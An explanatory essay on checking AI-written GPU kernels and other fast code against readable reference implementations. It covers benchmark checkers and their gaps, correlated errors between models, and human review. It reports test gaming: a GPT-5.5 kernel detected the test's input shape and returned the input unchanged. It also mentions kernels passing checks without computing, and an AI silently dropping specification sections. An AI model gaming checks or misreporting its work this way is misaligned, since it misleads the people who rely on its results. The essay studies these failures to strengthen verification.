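Attention lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text. For each token (a word or part of one), the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with every key to get a row of scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. If the queries, keys and values are the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and each query has d numbers, the result is

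softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Softmax replaces each score s in a row with e^s and divides by the total. In PyTorch, the formula becomes:

```python
def attention(Q, K, V):
    scores = Q @ K.transpose(-2, -1) / math.sqrt(Q.shape[-1])
    return torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1) @ V
```

Here `@` multiplies matrices, and `transpose` swaps rows and columns. Anyone who knows the formula can check this code in a minute. The code is slow on long texts because it stores a score for every pair of tokens. A text of 8,192 tokens needs 67 million scores, and the GPU writes them all to its main memory and reads them back.

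A fast kernel never stores the whole table. It works through the keys in blocks and keeps three things for each query: the largest score so far (m), the softmax denominator so far (l) and the weighted sum of values so far (o). For a new block with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, it computes

- m′ = the larger of m and the largest sⱼ
- l′ = l·e^(m−m′) + the sum of e^(sⱼ−m′)
- o′ = o·e^(m−m′) + the sum of e^(sⱼ−m′)·vⱼ

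After the last block, the answer is o/l. Subtracting the largest score stops the exponentials from overflowing and doesn't change the answer, because it scales o and l by the same factor.

Suppose a query has the scores 1, 2 and 3, and the corresponding values are 10, 20 and 30. Handled all at once, the denominator is e^(−2) + e^(−1) + e^0 = 0.135 + 0.368 + 1 = 1.503. With the blocks (1, 2) and (3), the calculation goes like this:

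| Stage | m | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block (1, 2) | 2 | 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 | 3.68 + 20 = 23.68 |
| Multiply l and o by e^(2−3) = 0.368 | 3 | 0.503 | 8.71 |
| After block (3) | 3 | 0.503 + 1 = 1.503 | 8.71 + 30 = 38.71 |

Both calculations give 1.503, and the output is 38.71/1.503, or about 25.75. A kernel that didn't rescale o would return about 35.7, which is larger than any of the values it is averaging. But the mistake has no effect when all the keys fit in one block, or when the first block contains the largest score. Blocks and rescaling don't appear in the formula, so someone who had read only the formula wouldn't know to test for this mistake.

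### Reference functions in hand-written projects

Programmers who write fast kernels by hand have often kept a plain version in the same project. As of 2025, FlashAttention's tests included a PyTorch function much like the one above. The tests ran it once in high precision to get the expected answer, and once in the kernel's lower precision to measure the normal error. They allowed the kernel up to about twice that error, so the tolerance varied with the inputs.

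In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, an operator could have a method called `forward_native`, written in ordinary PyTorch, alongside its versions for particular chips. vLLM could also fall back on that method, which gave its developers a reason to keep it working. In 2024, the programmer Andrej Karpathy published llm.c, which trains the language model GPT-2 without PyTorch. It has a plain C version of about 1,000 lines and a version for Nvidia GPUs. A separate folder contains several kernels for each operation, from simple to heavily optimized, with code that compares them with a C function. Readers can follow the steps from the reference to the fast code, much as they can in OptiTrust.

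### The references in KernelBench and its successors

KernelBench turned this arrangement into a test for language models. It has 250 tasks, each a short PyTorch program with fixed input shapes. The model must write a faster replacement, and a checker runs both versions on five random inputs. In early 2025, even the best models produced a correct kernel that was faster than PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Many similar benchmarks followed, and *D2K-Bench* (2026) lists 12 others.

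Correctness on KernelBench soon stopped being the main obstacle. In May 2026, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five separate attempts at each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the tasks with one operation or a short sequence of operations, and 96% of those with a complete model. But its kernels averaged only 0.88 times PyTorch's speed when PyTorch could use the GPU's faster mode for multiplying matrices.

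To create the tasks in FlashInfer-Bench, Xing and colleagues ran three open models on real users' prompts and recorded the shapes of the inputs that reached each kernel. For each task they supply a PyTorch function as the "single source of mathematical semantics". Tasks can't have optional settings, so a kernel that must behave differently in another setting gets a new task with its own reference. Kernels that choose the next word at random can't match a reference number by number, so the checker compares the frequencies of their choices with the correct probabilities.

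When a program such as vLLM calls an operation, FlashInfer-Bench can also automatically substitute the fastest kernel that has passed the comparison with the reference, with no change to vLLM's code. A kernel can therefore run in a working service because it passed that comparison, without anyone reading it first.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models, for Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. A language model extracted the PyTorch references from the models' source code, and human experts and language models reviewed them. The references are written for readability, and Lin and colleagues call them a functional specification. They measure speed against a separate, faster PyTorch version that they keep private, so the references don't need optimizations that would make them harder to read.

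| Benchmark | Who writes the reference | Shapes per task | Inputs compared | Tolerance | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Researchers, partly from public model code | One | Five random inputs at launch | 10^−2 at first, later 10^−4 for 32-bit numbers | GPT-5.5 solves 96–99% |
| KernelBench-Verified | The same references | One | Four sets of values | 10^−3 | As above, with the stricter tests |
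| FlashInfer-Bench | Researchers | About 50, from real use | Recorded or random values | Absolute plus relative error; looser for low-precision kernels | All 26 tasks solved |
| SOL-ExecBench | A language model, with expert review | About 16 | Several random trials | Measured separately for each input shape | All 235 problems solved |

The last two results come from an Amazon system that Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CompoundingKernel*. More than a thousand sessions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 worked at once. They started from the PyTorch definitions, without any existing kernels. By 11 November 2026, the system led all three public SOL-ExecBench rankings it had entered. On the 209 problems in those rankings, its kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as Nvidia's private baseline, although two were slower. Zhang and colleagues had tested single attempts, whereas Amazon's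 agents could measure a kernel and improve it hundreds of times.

### A softmax kernel that returned only zeros

A faulty kernel often runs normally and returns plausible numbers. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) classified 683 failures from several models. Among kernels that compiled, wrong values were by far the most common failure (257 cases).

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that the inputs and tolerance in KernelBench's softmax task let incorrect kernels pass. Each row has 393,216 inputs between 0 and 1, and its softmax outputs must add up to 1, so each output is at most e/393,216, or about 0.000007. The checker allowed an error of 0.0001. A kernel that filled the output with zeros passed, as did one that skipped half the output and one that stored every result one place too far to the right. Shorter rows or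 larger inputs would expose all three.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) added a different safeguard to its tests, comparing the share of nonzero values in the kernel's output with the share in the reference's. It also excluded four of KernelBench's first 60 tasks from its results because the comparison was uninformative for them.

A much smaller tolerance can reject correct kernels. *The FM Agent* (2025) had already tightened KernelBench's original limit from 10^−2 to 10^−4. Martínez and Sorensen found that, at 10^−4, the checker rejected a correct textbook matrix multiplication. Its results differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5, only because it added about a million products in a different order. The same limit was too loose for softmax but too strict for this long sum. SOL-ExecBench instead measures how much the reference's own results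 vary on random inputs and sets the limit 25% above that variation.

Zhang and colleagues found an error that depended only on the input values. ReLU, a common step in AI models, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's random inputs were all between 0 and 1, so ReLU left them all unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input shape and returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed the test and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, but given −0.5, it would have returned −0.5 instead of 0. The new checker also multiplies the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and multiplying by −1 exposes the error.

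In three other KernelBench tasks, the fault was in the reference. Zhang and colleagues found that these PyTorch programs return zero for every input. A kernel that returned zeros would match them for any choice of inputs and tolerance, so someone had to work out what the reference computed to find the fault.

### Shapes that the tests left out

Some errors appear only at certain sizes. A GPU kernel usually loads a fixed number of scores at a time, and if a row is shorter, the kernel must fill the empty places with a value that doesn't affect the result. For softmax that value is −∞, because e^(−∞) is 0. Suppose a kernel loads four scores at a time and fills empty places with 0 instead. For the scores 1, 2 and 3, it adds e^(0−3) = 0.050 to the denominator and gets 1.553 instead of 1.503. The same kernel is correct for a row of four scores, because there are no empty places to fill.

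Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted this bug in a softmax kernel. The kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes such as 256, but failed six of ten with awkward sizes such as 3 or 1,025. Another of Sarkar's ten faulty kernels computed attention block by block without rescaling o. All ten kernels passed a comparison at one fixed shape and failed when the shapes varied. Sarkar wrote the bugs, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often AI models make them.

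More extreme tests can also reject correct kernels. In a follow-up, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), tests with awkward sizes caught 78% of the faults without any false alarms. Tests with extreme values caught 99%, but they rejected correct kernels 94% of the time. An engineer who has to investigate that many false alarms will probably stop trusting the tests.

Qu and colleagues added both kinds of test to Amazon's system. One kernel calculated how to adjust the attention part of an image model during training. It was 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed the tests on every official input shape, but it failed on some other shapes because it used 16-bit arithmetic and its rounding error grew with the length of the sums. An agent fixed the error by splitting each number into parts that together kept more digits. The corrected kernel was only 4.17 times as fast as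 the baseline, but later agents built on it and reached 15.2 times.

Another kernel passed the tests for every input shape but overflowed on extreme values. The team discarded it, although the best replacement at the time ran at less than a third of its speed. The system ran the extra tests on about 95% of the kernels that set a new record in its search, and 1.8% of those failed.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the shapes fixed. Knowing the size in advance allows faster code, so a programmer may legitimately write a kernel for one shape. Whether a failure at another shape is a bug depends on which shapes the kernel is meant to support. The PyTorch function doesn't specify this, because it accepts almost any shape. FlashInfer-Bench solves this by stating beside each reference which dimensions are fixed and which may vary.

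Running a checker on code with known faults shows which ones it misses. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) applies this method, called mutation testing, to KernelBench, much as Valsorda did to Go's assembly. It has 124 rules for breaking a kernel, which the researchers applied to 208 verified kernels, according to the paper's data release, *KernelBench-M*. They complain that benchmark designers have been "patching their correctness checkers blind", fixing each gap without knowing how many remain.

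### Keeping the reference out of the agent's reach

Models have sometimes passed the comparison without doing the computation, so the reference and the checker must be protected from the agent. FlashInfer-Bench can run each kernel in a separate process so the kernel can't read the reference's answer from leftover memory. Its public ranking also uses some hidden inputs. SOL-ExecBench prepares the expected answers separately. In Amazon's system, the agents could read the results of earlier attempts but couldn't change them, and programs outside the model decided which kernels were correct.

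A kernel's measured time can also be checked against the GPU's maximum speed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. If a kernel finishes sooner than the GPU could carry out that many operations, either it has skipped some work or the timing is wrong.

### Proofs for the simpler kernels

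A kernel could also be correct on every ordinary input but wrong on one its author chose in advance. Random tests would almost never find that input, just as they would miss the bit counter's failure on 0xDEADBEEF. For this reason, Martínez and Sorensen want AI-written kernels to come with proofs. They had Claude agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language whose checker verifies that a program meets its specification before translating it into GPU code. With a person guiding and reviewing them, the agents produced verified kernels for all 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench.

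Only 14 of the proofs cover the exact floating-point result. The other 86 show that the calculation is algebraically correct but, like OptiTrust's, do not limit rounding error. The matrix multiplication that was off by 53.5 and a more careful one that differed by about 0.03 both satisfy the same specification.

Martínez and Sorensen argue that the specifications suit a one-time human review because they are short and many kernels can share them. In one specification, the result approximates the average squared difference between a list of predictions and a list of targets, and the kernel overwrites the predictions. Comparing the kernel's output with PyTorch's wouldn't reveal the overwriting, which matters to a programmer who still needs the predictions.

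Most of these verified kernels are slower than they could be, and the fastest kernels can't yet be proved correct. Before starting their search, Qu and colleagues looked for a tool that could verify kernels for Blackwell GPUs. None could handle the chips' newest matrix instructions, and the best candidate covered about 16% of the problems, so they checked their kernels only with tests.

### Who reads the kernels afterwards

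Amazon's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and Qu and colleagues say agents write kernels this long faster than a person can audit them. Each kernel is reviewed against a checklist before a person approves its publication. One such review rejected a kernel that had passed every automatic check but used an existing library to do the work. The reader of an old kernel is usually another agent, which receives the code with a suggestion for improving it. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which people redirected agents that got stuck but never wrote or edited the kernels.

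The PyTorch definition may be enough to move a kernel to a new chip if agents can rewrite the kernel from scratch. About 77% of Amazon's kernels use matrix instructions that only Blackwell GPUs have, so their central parts would have to be rewritten for another chip. But the agents wrote these kernels from the PyTorch definitions, with access to Nvidia's library code and the internet, and could presumably do so again. They would have to build and time every attempt on the new chip, and Qu and colleagues have yet to try the method on other hardware. The formula for attention was clearly not enough for human experts, who had it throughout the two years it took to bring FlashAttention to Hopper.

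Maintaining a kernel requires facts that the reference leaves out. The two lines of PyTorch for attention, for example, don't show how much memory a kernel will use or how long it will take to compile. According to Zhang and colleagues, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch, which could crash a program already close to its memory limit. Amazon's best kernel for one problem gave correct answers, but it consisted of dozens of source files, and Nvidia's site rejected three versions because they took more than five minutes to compile.

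They wouldn't help much with a bug in the rescaling step either. The three update rules for m, l and o would help, and a programmer could write them as a short, slow program that processes one block at a time. People could compare that program with the formula, then compare the kernel with the program to see which step had gone wrong. KernelBench, FlashInfer-Bench and SOL-ExecBench give an agent no credit for writing such a program.

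## When a coding agent writes both versions: shared errors and human review

Kernel benchmarks give the agent a reference, but most programming requests are a few sentences of English. If a rule demands a readable reference for such a request, someone has to write it. There are three ways to arrange this:

- A person writes the reference, and the agent writes the fast version.
- The agent writes the reference first, a person approves it, and the agent then writes the fast version.
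- The agent writes the fast version first and derives a reference from it afterwards.

A reference written by a person takes the most human time and can still be wrong, as the two faults in ShardStore's reference models show. Letting the agent write it takes less of people's time, but the same model then interprets the request for both versions. Comparing the versions can expose a slip in either one, but not a misunderstanding they share.

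### A refund that is wrong in both versions

Suppose a company gives an agent this request: "When a customer cancels, refund the unused days of the month." Customers can use the service until midnight on the day they cancel, so the company counts that day as used. The request doesn't mention this. The agent assumes that the service stops at once and writes this reference, with prices in cents:

```python
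def refund_ref(price, days_in_month, cancel_day):
    unused = 0
    for day in range(1, days_in_month + 1):
        if day >= cancel_day:
            unused = unused + 1
    return price * unused // days_in_month
```

It then writes a version without the loop:

```python
def refund_fast(price, days_in_month, cancel_day):
    return price * (days_in_month - cancel_day + 1) // days_in_month
```

For a $30 plan cancelled on 10 June, both functions return 2,100 cents. The company wanted 2,000, because only the 20 days from 11 to 30 June are unused. There are 118 combinations of month length and cancellation day, so a test can try them all at every price the company charges. The two versions will always agree, and a proof that they are equal would also succeed.

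The line `day >= cancel_day` shows the agent's choice more plainly than the `+ 1` does, so a billing manager who reads the reference has a fair chance of noticing the mistake, but a reviewer who doesn't know the midnight rule has almost no chance. Checking both functions against a single example from the company would be more reliable. A customer who cancels on 30 June should get nothing back, but both functions return 100 cents.

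The agent here wrote the fast version from its own reference, so the fast version repeated the misreading. Another agent, starting from the original sentence, might have read it differently, and comparing the two versions would then have exposed the ambiguity. How much using a second agent helps depends on how often separately written programs contain the same errors.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

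Engineers had reason to study whether separately written programs share errors long before coding agents existed. Some aircraft and railway systems run such programs side by side, in the hope that their errors will rarely coincide. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, both will fail on the same input one time in a million if their failures are independent, but may do so one time in a thousand if they contain the same mistake.

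In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a Pascal program for a simplified missile-defence system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 true-or-false results per input with those of a 28th, reference program.

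Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all involved students from both universities.

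Some of these faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0° and 1° are 1 and 0.99985, so a comparison with limited precision can treat the two angles as equal. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and other students remembered to check for only one of these cases. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, and Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had already been corrected after its use in an earlier experiment.

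The result started a long dispute. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, who objected that the programs were classroom exercises, written without a proper development process and accepted after too few tests. They cited a later UCLA study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether failures coincided, and that quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

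One of the objections matters more for reference implementations than it did for aircraft. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that programs that fail together produce a wrong result only if their errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable answer has failed too, which is fair for aircraft. But when engineers check fast code against a reference, two different wrong answers still disagree, so the check detects the error. The count of 1,255 may therefore overstate what a comparison would miss, though probably not by much, because a true-or-false result can be wrong in only one way.

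### Language models share errors too

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents and the original specification. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 87 pairs of programs from different agent tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

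The most common mistake, made by many of the faulty programs, was to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius by computing the circle that passes through all three. That circle can be larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2 centered at (2, 0), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 2.5. With a limit of 2.2, these programs would wrongly report that the points don't fit. An agent that makes this mistake in a reference could easily repeat it in the fast version, and a second agent from another company could confirm the wrong result.

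Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote among three programs, which cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed only 419 times. But at the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and trios 419, so voting did very little to correct errors that many programs shared.

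Using several models helps more than asking one model several times. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models, most of them small or fairly old. Voting among five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from one model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a misread requirement often matters.

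Studies outside programming measure more directly how often models give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%, so asking a person to settle the disagreements would be more useful than counting votes. Models have many more ways to be wrong when writing code than when answering a multiple-choice question.

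It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, but Nogueira and colleagues found that, on code, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Either way, agreement between two models is much weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their errors were independent.

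### References derived from finished code

If the agent derives the reference from the fast version, any bug it mistakes for intended behaviour becomes part of the specification. Tests also have to specify correct behaviour, so studies of them provide the closest evidence.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written only from the task description detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14%. Once the models could see the code, adding the description barely helped. Even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the code did.

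In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. One method was supposed to compare the contents of two texts, but returned false for "abc" and "abc" if they were stored as different types. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring the method to return false. On average, each model wrote 138 tests that enforced a bug and 104 that detected one.

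Zhao and colleagues then had each model describe what the code was meant to do and write tests from that description, without the code. The number of tests that enforced a bug fell to 113, and the number that detected one rose to 187. Including the code with the description undid most of the benefit. Models that saw corrected code wrote 304 tests that would have detected the bugs, so a description derived from faulty code captures only part of the intended behaviour.

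If nobody has the original request, one agent session could describe the purpose of the old code, and another could write the reference from that description without seeing the code. Deriving a reference directly from the code makes sense if the existing behaviour is the requirement, as it was when Kling translated Ladybird's JavaScript compiler. For new code, the agent should write the reference before the optimized version.

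### What reviewers notice

When the agent writes the reference first, the person who approves it has to catch any misreading of the request. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a similar kind of review. They showed 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions, each with an assertion, which is a line of code stating something that must be true of the result. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct.

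They were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, so on the incorrect ones they did no better than a coin toss. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without repeats. With shorter names, its incorrect assertion was:

```python
assert r == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and r.count(v) == 1])
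```

If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The expression on the right keeps both 1s from `a` and gives [1, 1], so the assertion fails on a correct result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

People took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one. Experience made no measurable difference. Comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy, and comments that left something out made people more confident than having no comment. An agent's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for checking its reference.

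A reference program may be easier to judge than these dense one-line assertions, because it works in steps and a reviewer can run it. In a follow-up where ten programmers thought aloud, assertions tended to be easier when the programmers could match them clause by clause with the description. That favours references that follow the order of the request. The programmers also spent only about two minutes on each item, and older models had written the assertions.

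More careful review can find errors that proofs miss. For *AuXSpec* (2026), people reviewed 300 small formal programming problems and found errors in 21. Another surfaced during a proof. Fourteen of the errors were in the specifications. Only the reviewers found nine of the errors, after a machine had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement. Two errors passed the review and appeared when someone tried to prove the program correct, and it is unknown how many escaped both checks.

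None of these studies tests whether reviewers can find errors by reading a reference, which a reference rule depends on. A direct test would give reviewers a request, a readable reference with a planted misreading of it, and the fast version, then measure how many reviewers find the error from each version and how long they take. The studies also don't show whether people find a larger share of the errors in shorter code, which is the main reason to expect a short reference to help. *SpecSyn* (2026) had 17 students rate 70 pairs of code and specification for clarity and accuracy, but Kaufman and Murali's results give reason not to treat such ratings as evidence that readers would notice mistakes.

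There is better evidence that people are reviewing the code itself less closely. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, though comments are only a rough measure of attention. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

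Other agents can do part of the reviewing. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6% of the bugs people caught before accepting a change and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. People and agents tended to catch different bugs. But an agent can't check code against a convention that nobody has written down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI reviewers without a specification caught from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how much domain knowledge a bug required. One function interpolated rates by the wrong method, but in all five reviews the AI reviewer raised a point about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

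### Should people review specifications instead of code?

Pant proposes that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof". Coding agents can submit hundreds or thousands of changes a week, more than people can read. Because a mistaken specification leads to an implementation proved correct against the wrong requirement, Pant wants someone to review the specification, or try it on concrete inputs, before the agent writes any code.

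*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes an online-banking program built in much this way, with nobody reading the code line by line. When the program grew from one-time to scheduled operations, the code became much longer, but the program's central conservation rule and the proof of that rule stayed the same. This is a strong argument for reviewing specifications, since one careful reading can remain useful through many rewrites of the code. The evidence that the resulting program works correctly is weaker. It consists mainly of the proof and of simulation output that looked right, and nobody separately counted errors.

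Critics can reply that specifications are incomplete, and the refund request is a small example. Specifications can also be as hard to read as code, as Kaufman and Murali's programmers found, and they can be long. The UCLA study in the dispute with Knight and Leveson used a 64-page specification for programs of roughly 1,300 lines, and an earlier experiment used a 73-page one for programs averaging 300 lines. In the banking project, the AI sometimes silently dropped whole sections once specifications exceeded a few pages.

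A reference implementation gives an answer for every input, but it is short only if a simple method exists. Matrix multiplication has one, but any correct version of a tax calculation with forty exceptions, even a slow one, must handle all forty. Requiring a reference therefore helps much more with code that is hard to read because someone optimized it than with code that is hard to read because its requirements are complicated.

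### What the code computes and why it works

Someone who has read `refund_ref` knows what `refund_fast` returns, as long as the two agree. To understand why `refund_fast` works, they also need to know that there are n − c + 1 whole numbers from c to n. That is quick to see, but the reason OpenAI's integer multiplication algorithm works is hard to follow even for specialists such as David Harvey.

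Many changes don't require understanding the optimized code. If the company decides to refund the day of cancellation after all, someone can edit the reference and have an agent produce a new fast version. But changing how the code works, such as making a kernel use less memory, requires a person or agent who understands the existing method or can invent another.

A reference helps only partly with debugging. It shows that an output is wrong and what it should have been, but rarely where the fault is. Verkor's agent still had to search 403 signals after Spike exposed the wrong register write. If agents do all the debugging, people can manage without the knowledge needed to find faults until the agents get stuck. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin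 in which programmers who used AI while learning a new library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging.

Learning from an AI's discovery requires knowing why it works, so a reference implementation alone isn't enough. A series of intermediate programs, like OptiTrust's steps, would help more. Each program would give up enough speed to stay readable and would differ from the previous one by one idea.

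Bodkin and colleagues want AI laboratories to test for this deeper knowledge through comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work would explain it to an independent auditor without AI help. The auditor would ask what the work does, why it was designed that way, which algorithms it uses and how it fails. Someone who had read only the reference could answer the first question and little else. If nobody could explain an important part, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depends on the work. The standard would be lower for the inner workings of neural networks, which nobody understands well. No laboratory has yet tried these audits, and they would be excessive for a billing function. They do show, however, that approving a reference is little evidence that the reviewers understand the work.

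### A draft rule for coding agents

Parts of such a rule already exist. Go Wiki's assembly policy requires a reference and side-by-side tests, Cedar's team keeps a feature experimental until it has a Lean model, and Verkor told its agent to check the processor against Spike. Hsu had an agent write a reference, but only the test program used it. A rule for agents that write both versions could combine these practices with the evidence above:

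1. The rule applies when speed has made the code hard to read and a much simpler version is possible. Code that is already simple needs no second version.
2. The agent writes the reference before the fast version, working from the request and following its order. It lists every question that the request leaves open and the answer it chose.
3. A named person who knows the purpose of the code answers those questions and approves the reference. This person also supplies a few examples with expected results, including extreme cases, without looking at the agent's answers.
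4. For important code, a different model writes a second reference from the request alone. The person settles any disagreement between the two.
5. The agent can't change the reference, the examples or the comparison without new approval. Otherwise it could make a failing test pass by changing the definition.
6. The agent states what counts as agreement and how it generates inputs, then plants errors in the fast version to check that the comparison catches them.
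7. A short list beside the reference names what it leaves out, such as speed, memory use, timing leaks or behaviour after a crash, and says how the team checks each one.
8. If people will have to maintain the method or want to learn from it, the agent also supplies intermediate versions, and at least one person must be able to explain them unaided.

For the refund function, the list of open questions would include "Does the day of cancellation count as used?" if the agent noticed the question, and the company could answer it in a few seconds. If the agent missed it, the mistake would still show up in the example of a customer who cancels on 30 June.

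The cost can only be estimated roughly. Kaufman and Murali's programmers took 133.5 seconds on average to judge an item, and the list example is about a dozen lines long with its documentation, which makes about 11 seconds a line. For 10,000 lines of fast code, the proportions in ShardStore and Cedar then give these figures:

| Text | Lines | One reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reference as short as ShardStore's models | 100 | 18 minutes |
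| Reference as long as Cedar's model, relative to the Rust code without its parser | 1,400 | 4.3 hours |
| Comparison code, as in ShardStore | 1,900 | 5.8 hours |
| Fast version | 10,000 | 31 hours |

The programmers missed half of the incorrect assertions at that speed, so a serious review would take longer, perhaps several times as long. The ratios are more informative than the hours. Reading the reference takes between a hundredth and a seventh of the time needed to read the fast code. Reading the reference instead saves little when the simplest one available is four-fifths as long as the code, as in Ladybird's translation. The saving also shrinks if someone has to read all of the comparison code. The list of omissions and the rule for what counts as agreement are most worth a person's time.

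A team would also need to check that people understand the work they approve, and random audits could do this in a modest amount of time. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if people fail to understand a quarter of the work they approve, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. With a limit of 90 minutes each, these audits would take at most about 26 hours, plus preparation. If people fail to understand only 5% of the work, a 99% chance requires 90 audits.
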